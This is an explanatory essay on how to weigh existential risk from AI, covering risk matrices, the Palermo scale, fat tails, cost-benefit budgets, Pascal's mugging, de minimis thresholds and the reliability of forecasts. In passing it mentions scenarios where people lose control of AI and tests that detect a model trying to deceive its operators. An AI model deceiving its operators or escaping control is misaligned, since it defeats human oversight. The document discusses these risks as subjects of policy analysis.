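Some governments compare emergencies using a matrix that scores likelihood and impact separately. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes how officials score 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. For each one, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or within two years for malicious threats, because these change faster. They then score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A future pandemic gets a 4 for likelihood (5–25%) and a 5 for impact, the highest score.

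AI has no place of its own on the matrix because the UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a continuous long-term challenge like climate change or antimicrobial resistance. The *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that estimates of probability and impact work less well for such risks, so officials assess them separately. AI still influences the matrix indirectly, because departments must consider how it worsens sudden emergencies such as cyber attacks. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a Cabinet Office minister's written answer from February, adds that the science and technology department keeps a separate register for AI, which includes scenarios where people lose control of it.

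AI's absence therefore doesn't show that the government thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the prime minister told a committee of MPs that the UK's AI Security Institute thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the Institute was not certain of this.

Putting AI on the matrix would not help the sceptic much anyway. A five-year window leaves out a catastrophe in 2040, however likely it is. Excluding highly unlikely extremes would probably exclude extinction. The top score for deaths covers any number above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people in the UK would get the same 5 as one that killed all 69 million.

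In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can reliably rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. This is because risks of very different sizes can fall in the same cell. On the UK's scales, a score of 3 for likelihood covers 1% to 5%, and a score of 4 for deaths covers 201 to 1,000, so two risks in that cell could have expected losses of two deaths and 50 deaths.

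A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. On the UK's scales, a 6% chance of 250 deaths scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for deaths, while a 4.9% chance of 900 deaths scores 3 and 4. Yet the second risk has an expected loss of 44 deaths, almost three times the first's 15. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. He also pointed out that a matrix omits the cost of reducing each risk, so it isn't enough on its own to divide up a budget.

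The UK's scales avoid some of these problems. Each step in likelihood is roughly a factor of five, as is each step in deaths up to 1,000, so adding the two scores ranks risks approximately by expected deaths, though the register's overall impact score also covers six other kinds of harm. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* calls the register a planning tool, not a prediction. A matrix may be good enough for deciding which emergencies hospitals and councils should rehearse, but it isn't designed for a risk that could be a million times larger than the smallest one in its top band.

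### Asteroids and the background risk

Astronomers who find an asteroid on a threatening course face a similar problem, since the chance of impact is usually tiny and the damage could be enormous. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed what became known as the Palermo scale. It compares a particular asteroid with the background risk, the chance that any asteroid of the same size or larger will hit the Earth before the date in question. New Space Economy (2026) gives the formula as

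P = log₁₀[p / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5).

Here p is the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth, T is the number of years until the possible impact, E is the energy of the impact in megatons, and f is the number of background impacts per year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means that the asteroid is exactly as threatening as the background. Because the scale is logarithmic, a value of +2 means that it is a hundred times as threatening, and −2 means a hundredth as threatening. Values between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring.

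For example, on 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1%. If the impact released about 8 megatons, the formula gives a background rate of 0.0057 a year, or about one impact of that energy every 176 years. Over the 7.8 years until the possible impact, that rate adds up to 4.5%. Dividing 3.1% by 4.5% gives about 0.7, and the logarithm of 0.7, about −0.16, is the asteroid's rating on the scale.

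So even when headlines reported a 1-in-32 chance of impact, the asteroid was somewhat less of a threat than all the others of its size combined, most of them undiscovered. Within a week, further observations cut the probability to about 0.004%, and the Palermo value fell to about −3.

AI catastrophes have no known background rate to divide by. The nearest substitute is the natural rate of human extinction, from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated from how long humans have survived that this rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which gives at most 0.085% over the 74 years to 2100. The sceptic's original probability of 1 in 10,000 is about an eighth of this, or −0.9 on a Palermo-style scale. Her corrected probability of 0.11% is slightly above it, at +0.1. Because 0.085% is an upper limit, both scores could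 be much higher.

On this comparison, a risk that sounds negligible may be as large as all natural threats to human survival combined. That doesn't make it large in absolute terms. A sceptic can reply that nature is very unlikely to kill everyone, and that people don't spend much on most of those threats either. The Palermo scale shows which asteroids deserve attention first, but not how much money to spend on any of them.

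### When the worst outcomes dominate

In the table of AI scenarios, the least likely row contributes nearly all of the expected loss. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed how much unlikely outcomes can contribute to expected loss. His "dismal theorem" concerns fat-tailed probability distributions, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly than in a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve. There, extreme outcomes become improbable so fast that they hardly affect the average.

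Weitzman's argument has three steps.

1. Nobody has much data on extreme warming. Someone who has to learn from a few observations how variable the future is should use a distribution with fatter tails than the bell curve.
2. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. In a common version of this assumption, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
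3. To find what people should pay today to be slightly better off in a catastrophe, multiply the value of a dollar at each level of consumption by the probability of that level, and add up the results. As outcomes get worse, the value of a dollar rises faster than their probability falls, so the sum is infinite.

Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have for slightly more safety. He did not recommend that. He limited how bad the worst outcome could be, which makes the sum finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the limit, and nobody knows what it should be. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis can be badly misleading if it leaves out unlikely but extreme outcomes.

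William Nordhaus, another economist who worked on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption nears zero. Otherwise, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. The second condition is hard to believe, because people accept a small chance of death whenever they drive to the shops, and they would never do so if they regarded death as an infinite loss. Nordhaus also thought that nobody had yet shown that extreme outcomes dominate the economics of climate change.

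Nordhaus's reply works well for AI as long as the loss includes only people alive today. AI can't kill more than 8.2 billion of them, so the expected number of deaths is finite. (Counting future generations makes the possible loss vastly larger, which raises the question of whether a probability can be too small to count.)

A milder version of Weitzman's warning still applies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills at least one million people, and that this probability falls tenfold each time the toll rises tenfold. Tolls between one and ten million then add about 23,000 deaths to the expected loss, as do tolls between ten and a hundred million and tolls between a hundred million and a billion. The total, up to and including extinction, is about 100,000. A planner who took ten million deaths as the reasonable worst case and ignored higher tolls would miss more than three-quarters of that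 total. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step, the planner would miss only about a tenth. A sceptic who is confident that the worst outcomes contribute little therefore needs evidence about how fast the probability falls. There is hardly any, because no AI disaster has come close to killing a million people.

### From expected loss to a budget

US agencies compare lives with money using the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of a particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

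Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000). The United States has about 340 million people, so the programme prevents 34,000 expected American deaths. At $10 million per death, that is worth $340 billion, or about 1.1% of the country's annual output, before counting people abroad or future generations. A programme would have to remove the entire risk to be worth that much if a sceptic keeps her original estimate of 1 in 10,000, but only about a tenth of it if she accepts the corrected 0.11%.

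This calculation applies the $10 million to a very different kind of risk from those it is based on. Economists derive it mostly from small, separate dangers, for example from the extra pay that people demand for hazardous jobs. Someone might pay more to prevent a disaster that would also kill her children and everybody who could remember her. A catastrophe in 2090 would kill few people who are adults today, so today's adults have less selfish reason to prevent it than to prevent one in 2035. The $340 billion is a reasonable figure for a reduction in near-term risk, but it is probably too high for a reduction that comes mostly late in the century, unless it also counts people not yet born.

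### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones turned the same idea into a model. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a typical American divides her income between consumption and reducing a danger that will either kill everyone or pass at the end of a fixed period. If δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and X is the total spent, measured in years of gross domestic product (GDP), the remaining risk works out as

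δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^X.

Jones's baseline case assumes a 1% risk and a ten-year period. It also assumes that money can remove half of the risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that portion. Jones values a remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

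Changing one assumption at a time changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
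| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values for the main assumptions, including an initial risk from zero to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones's conclusion that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

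Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened, though he admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that societies sometimes pay a lot for safety, but in 2020 people could already see the danger in hospitals.

The model's results look too high, even on its own assumptions. In the baseline, ten years of spending cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000 to each American. GDP per person is $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000, four times as much as the benefit. This seems to be because the March 2025 version of the paper compares the value of a whole remaining life with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

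If the model counted the cost of all ten years of spending, the first dollar spent in the baseline would return only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending would become worthwhile if the initial risk were above about 2.4%, or if spending a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the removable risk. In the abstract published with the final chapter, Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios. That recommendation requires either a higher risk or more effective spending than his baseline assumes.

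This result supports the sceptic less than it seems to. The baseline assumes that spending a full year of American output, about $31 trillion, would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. It also assumes that the first billion dollars does only about 1.4 times as much good as the average billion in that total. Jones chose these values because nobody has measured the real ones. If some early measures are cheap and unusually effective, a small budget could be well worth spending even if a huge one would not be.

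### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should do more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They contrast this with an argument from longtermism, the view that what happens to people in the far future matters enormously. On that argument, the future could contain so many people that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation has to make extreme sacrifices. They think this goes too far for a democratic government. They want governments to count what their own citizens would pay for safety, and argue that this is enough to justify more spending.

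They still give longtermism a limited role. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, an online version of their argument, proposes that governments should also pay for measures that mainly benefit the distant future if people alive now are willing to pay for them. For example, a community might want a refuge that would help humanity recover from a disaster, just as it might want to preserve a cathedral.

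Jones cites their work and agrees that the case for spending does not depend on counting benefits to future generations. But the two arguments require different information. Jones's model calculates the best total budget, so it requires a formula for how the risk falls with every additional dollar. A standard cost-benefit test can assess one programme at a time, using only its cost and effect. Both results depend heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk. If a programme reduces the risk by half as much as its planners expected, its benefits are also halved, and a programme that doesn't reduce the risk at all isn't worth funding, however high the estimated risk.

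### When nobody knows what the money would achieve

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how much a given sum spent on AI safety reduces the chance of extinction. Someone can multiply 340 million lives by $10 million, but the reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the example above is an assumption that no experiment supports.

One response is to work backwards from the cost. A programme breaks even if the reduction in risk, multiplied by $3,400 trillion (the value of 340 million lives at $10 million each), equals what it costs. The results show how effective a programme would have to be:

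| Cost of the programme | Reduction in risk needed | As a share of a 1 in 10,000 risk | As a share of a 0.11% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 340 million | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 | 29% | 2.7% |

The amount in the top row is roughly what the US government gives its AI standards centre each year, according to the Associated Press. Even the sceptic with the lowest estimate would struggle to argue that a competent centre can't remove 0.003% of the risk. Before supporting a $100 billion programme, she could demand strong evidence that it would remove more than a quarter of the risk. In Jones's baseline, a billion dollars reduces the risk by about 1 in 9 million, which is too little to break even.

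When the stakes are this high, break-even figures can make almost any cheap programme seem worthwhile, because the reduction in risk it has to achieve is so small. Spending $1,000 on reciting poetry to data centres would break even if it had a 1 in 3.4 trillion chance of saving humanity, and nobody can prove that it doesn't. So the case for a programme should include a plausible explanation of how it would reduce the risk, just as the case for fearing a catastrophe should include a plausible explanation of how it could happen.

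Some programmes might also increase the risk. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful, which speeds up its development, and strict rules in one country might allow a less careful developer elsewhere to take the lead. Suppose a programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then only 2% of what it would be if success were certain, so the programme must be fifty times more effective to break even. A critic who thinks the chances are the other way round would expect more funding to increase the risk.

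Asteroid tracking avoids most of these difficulties because astronomers can measure their progress. They know roughly how many large asteroids exist and how many they have found, and a few more nights of observation reduced the estimated probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth from worrying to negligible. AI safety researchers have no comparable count of the dangers they have found and those that remain. They can measure smaller things, such as how often a test detects a model that is trying to deceive its operators, or whether a safeguard stops people from getting help with a biological weapon. Estimating from these results how much the risk of extinction has fallen still takes judgement, but the results can at least show that a programme has failed.

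Doing nothing also has an unknown effect. Kaplan and Garrick's reply to the critics of nuclear reactors applies here. A government that refuses to fund research until someone has measured the benefit is also assuming, without measurement, that the benefit is close to zero. That may be a sensible default for a programme costing $100 billion, but to reject one costing $10 million, the sceptic would have to be extraordinarily sure of that assumption or have a better use for the money.

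## Ask whether the probability is too small to count

Someone who multiplies probability by impact, and puts no limit on impact, can use any probability above zero to justify any sacrifice. If the stakes are high enough, even reciting poetry to data centres can pass a break-even test. This is a serious objection to multiplying at all. It also suggests a quick way to dismiss the risk from AI, by not counting a catastrophe if its probability is low enough, however bad it would be.

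### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Critics often reply that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists. Every choice then has some chance of an infinite reward, and so the same infinite expected value, which leaves no reason to prefer one choice to another.

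This reply doesn't solve the version of the problem in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still, but finite. Multiplying it by a probability with millions of zeros after the decimal point would hardly reduce it.

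In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with an offer. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to persuade Pascal to hand over a wallet containing 10 livres.

1. The mugger promises to return tomorrow with ten times the money. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal answers that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100.
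2. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion.
3. Ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days.
4. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one that Pascal gives up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

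Pascal's defence in the first step was good because he lowered the probability as the promise grew. He abandoned it in the second step by committing to a probability before he heard the size of the promise. If the chance of receiving N happy days is always below 1/N, no promise is worth more than one happy day. In support of such a rule, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so a claim to that power becomes less believable as the number grows. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who followed this rule would have to reject even strong evidence that she could help a vast number of people.

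### The case for fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a large enough prize, however small, is better than the certainty of a modest good. Most philosophers who discuss it find it absurd. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) accepts it because he thinks every way of rejecting it is worse. He also distrusts people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

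Wilkinson's simplest argument starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. Multiplying that probability by 99.9999% again, in return for far more lives, seems better still. After about 21 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last is better than saving one life for certain. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some point in the sequence, no number of extra lives can make up for a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of success. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

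Such a person might put a ceiling on value, so that each additional life counts for less as the total approaches the ceiling. Her decisions would then depend on facts that seem irrelevant. If she counts all the good in history, her vote on AI safety would depend partly on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, because that affects how close the total is to the ceiling. She could instead ignore all probabilities below some cutoff. But then she would prefer a chance just above the cutoff of curing one headache to a chance just below it of saving ten billion lives.

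Wilkinson's last argument uses the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which historians know even less than about Egypt.

1. Suppose someone prefers a modest certain good to a tiny chance of a vast one, however vast it is.
2. She cares about the total good in history and is very uncertain how much of it occurred in the Indus Valley. If her uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, adding it to both options makes the gamble at least as likely as the safe option to reach any total she might name, and more likely to reach some. She should therefore prefer the gamble.
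3. She could spend years on research until she knew exactly what happened in the Indus Valley. Whatever she found, her uncertainty would be gone, and she would prefer the safe option again.

She therefore has to take the gamble today even though she knows she would reject it if she learned more, whatever she learned. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the game saves two lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Fanaticism implies that some game of this general kind is better than any prize it could give. Suppose there are two such games with separate coins, and the prizes in the second are slightly larger. The second is clearly the better game.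 But a fanatic who plays it knows in advance that, whatever she wins, she will wish she still had the first game to play instead, because an unplayed game is better than any actual prize.

So Wilkinson's premises contradict each other and can't establish fanaticism, though some other argument might. Russell says that he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and that every consistent view is very strange. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reject fanaticism and argue that a reasonable person's attitude to risk may depend on how much is at stake. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues on the other side that nobody can consistently satisfy all the intuitions against fanaticism. A sceptic about AI who wants to ignore very small probabilities is therefore taking a position that philosophers haven't refuted, but that still has counterintuitive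 consequences.

### Thresholds for ignoring a risk

A *de minimis* risk is one so small that a decision-maker may ignore it. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon set the limit at 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next day, and Buffon observed that healthy men of that age don't worry about it. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) discusses later proposals, including one in a million and one in a trillion. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his threshold at about one in two quadrillion.

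Monton argues from the fact that people live only once. The usual reason for maximising expected value is that good and bad luck average out over many decisions, but nobody lives long enough for a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble to pay off. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because countless people make decisions that affect the world, and their luck can average out even if one person's can't. His reply works for independent gambles, such as thousands of separate medical trials, but less well for extinction, because everyone who tries to prevent an AI catastrophe is betting on the same event.

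The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another defence. He argues that because people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, a rule that lets them ignore events with a probability of zero has to allow a small margin of error. Wilkinson answers that the rule with this margin would need a further margin for the same reason. Someone who may ignore a one-in-a-million chance could then ignore a chance of two in a million, then three, and eventually any chance at all.

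Any exact threshold is also arbitrary, since there is no good reason to ignore a probability of one in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. The philosopher Martin Peterson therefore prefers a vague limit. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that even a vague limit must depend on how many people are exposed. Peterson thinks nobody doubts that a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death is negligible, but in an imaginary world of 10²⁰ people, that risk would kill about 100 million.

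If the limit depends on how many people are exposed, dividing them into smaller groups can get around it. Suppose officials may ignore a one-in-a-million chance of death whenever it affects no more than 10,000 people. A new chemical imposes that risk on everyone in a country of ten million, made up of 1,000 towns of 10,000 people each. Officials in each town can ignore the chemical, yet it will probably kill about ten people across the country, and the chance that it kills at least one is over 99.99%. The country could apply the rule to its whole population instead, but Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that it would then have to consider future generations and every other chemical that they might encounter. A threshold is attractive mainly because it saves people from analysing small risks, so a rule that requires this much analysis is of little use.

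AI risk is easy to split in the same way. The sceptic's corrected estimate of 0.11% by 2100 is about 1 in 67,000 a year. If 20 companies share this risk equally, each is responsible for about 1 in 1.3 million a year, which is below a threshold of one in a million. Every company could then dismiss its share, although the total risk would be unchanged. Buffon's limit has the same weakness, because a man who faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day would have a 3.6% chance of dying within a year.

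Two other definitions of a negligible risk might appeal to the sceptic. Under the first, a risk from human activity is negligible if it is no larger than the natural risk of the same kind. Her original estimate of 1 in 10,000 could pass this test, since it is below the upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. But Lundgren and Stefánsson note, following Peterson, that some natural risks deserve attention too, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) offers the second definition, which replaces probability with a measure of how abnormal the event would be. A particular ticket winning the lottery is very improbable but still normal, whereas it would be abnormal for a witness with no reason to lie to invent an entire story. AGI might have seemed abnormal when nobody could see a path to it, but that is harder to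 defend after years of steady progress.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also reject Smith's version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). One of their objections applies to any rule that ignores small risks altogether. In their earlier paper, they imagine an analyst who ranks paints for a playground by their effects on health. If two paints differ only in that one has a tiny additional chance of doing harm, an analyst who ignores such chances has to rank them equally, even though one is plainly safer.

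### Where AI falls

Published estimates of existential risk from AI mostly range from about 0.1% to 10%. Even 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold, the highest proposed, and a thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold. The sceptic's original estimate of 1 in 10,000 equals Buffon's threshold, but her corrected estimate is well above it. She may still decide that the risk deserves little money, but she can't say that it is too improbable to consider.

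Other institutions routinely deal with probabilities this small. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss so severe that it has only a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. Aviation regulators are much stricter. They expect manufacturers to show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, because airliners fly tens of millions of hours every year. These comparisons show that a probability of 0.1% is not small enough to count as Pascal's mugging, though they don't prove that AI deserves similar treatment, since insurers and engineers have far better data. A reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Pascal's mugging*, notes that people sometimes use the term for any case with high stakes, but that it properly applies only when the probability is also tiny.

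If a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, her estimate is below the thresholds of 1 in 10,000 and one in a million, though still above those of Peterson and Monton. But she doesn't need a threshold as long as she counts only people alive today. Multiplying her estimate by the world's population gives an expected loss of about eight deaths, which is already enough reason to spend very little. Her estimate is harder to defend. If the chance of catastrophe would be 2% if her reasoning were wrong, the probability that it is wrong must be below 1 in 20 million.

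### The total risk and one person's share

Even when a risk is far above every threshold, the amount by which any one person changes it can be far below them. Suppose a billion-dollar safety programme would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, and every dollar contributes equally. A donor who gives $3,710 then has about a 1 in 2.7 billion chance of preventing extinction. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the same amount spent on malaria bed nets would prevent the death of one young child.

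With 8.2 billion people alive, the donation to AI safety would save three lives in expectation, though it would almost certainly save none. If the programme reduced the risk by only one in a million, the expected number would fall to 0.03, and the bed nets would save about 33 times as many lives. The donor can compare the two donations without deciding whether fanaticism is true.

Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would refuse to donate in either case. The philosopher Petra Kosonen separates the claim that existential risks are too improbable to matter from the claim that no one person can reduce them enough to matter. She rejects the first claim because the risks are above any reasonable threshold. The second is harder to answer. One reply is to consider what a group can do. The billion-dollar programme would need about 270,000 such donors, and if each refused because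 her own chance of success was too small, none of the risk would be removed.

According to one well-known calculation, the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Few people think this alone makes voting irrational, and the Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. The comparison works only if the combined effort can succeed. Many votes together certainly decide an election, but a billion dollars spent on badly chosen safety research might achieve nothing. A government considering the whole programme can't use the small size of one donor's share as an excuse, because it controls the entire budget.

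### Counting people who don't exist yet

Tiny probabilities matter much more when people count future generations. As Russell recounts, Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could contain 10²³ people. Even on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting existential risk by one in a million million million million would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. Anyone who accepts this is close to paying the mugger. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic.

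David Thorstad, who criticised the habit of giving bold claims a 1% probability, thinks that such arguments greatly overstate the value at stake. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century that it survives has value v. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

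Suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival secures this century and the expected value of all later ones, which together come to v/r. The programme is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth only one century. These values don't depend on the size of the risk, because a higher risk gives the programme more to remove but also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards for some other reason.

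The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in each later century. Humanity could then expect to last about 10,000 centuries if it survived this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would add an expected 200 centuries, 2,000 times as much as in the simple model. Claims of astronomical value therefore depend on the risk falling very low soon and staying there. Some people expect this because a well-designed superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, but Thorstad thinks they need much stronger evidence.

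He also objects to calculations that assume humanity will survive for an extremely long time and fill all the available space. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, the average extinction risk per century would have to be below about 1 in 720,000. Populations may also stop growing long before they run out of room, as birth rates in rich countries already suggest.

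Thorstad's argument doesn't affect the case based on people alive today, and it doesn't make the future worthless. One century may contain the lives of more than ten billion people, so even a tenth of a century has great value. But the argument greatly weakens the case for acting on a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance, which matters only if the payoff is astronomically large. Rejecting fanaticism may not be enough to do this. Wilkinson reports an earlier argument by Tarsney that anyone sufficiently uncertain about how much life the universe contains should still accept many gambles with about a one-in-a-billion chance of success, for the same reason as in the Indus Valley example.

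## Decide what to do when no probability can be trusted

Expected losses and thresholds are useful only if someone has a credible estimate of the probability. The sceptic could reject every calculation so far by denying that anyone has one. If nobody can estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity, then 3%, 0.1% and one in a billion are all guesses, and so is any expected loss calculated by multiplying one of them by 8.2 billion lives.

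The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a number that nobody can explain doesn't provide one. They don't object to academics making these forecasts or companies using them.

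### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can win over a doubter in only three ways. She can point to similar events in the past, derive the probability from a reliable theory, or ask people to trust her judgement because she has been right before.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among a group of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the group they choose. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence, or whether people would lose control of it.

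Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but that assumption is much less well supported than any in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't help estimate whether people could control AGI.

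That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on a chart of the results. Participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their minds.

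Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can show whom to believe. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability of an event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. F is better, but they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F scores higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

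Those totals are so high because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned such a rare event, roughly a thousand would be enough, which is demanding but not absurd. Still, someone who is good at forecasting dam failures and freak election results may have no special insight into superintelligence. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a much better objection than the number of questions needed.

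Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that scoring rules also push estimates up, because one common rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who wrongly says zero. The scoring argument is weaker than the one about who becomes a forecaster. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for calculating an expected loss.

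Other writers share part of this scepticism. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found no single best method. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* generally favours putting numbers on uncertainty, but treats a 15% chance of doom as a different kind of number from the chance that a bridge collapses.

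None of this helps the argument for dismissal, which requires the catastrophe to be unlikely. If the experts' 3% has no basis, neither does the sceptic's 1 in 10,000, and she can't claim both that nobody knows the probability and that it is low.

### What a refusal to give a number implies

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities for events that happen only once, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to that in principle, but they argue that forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to guide a government.

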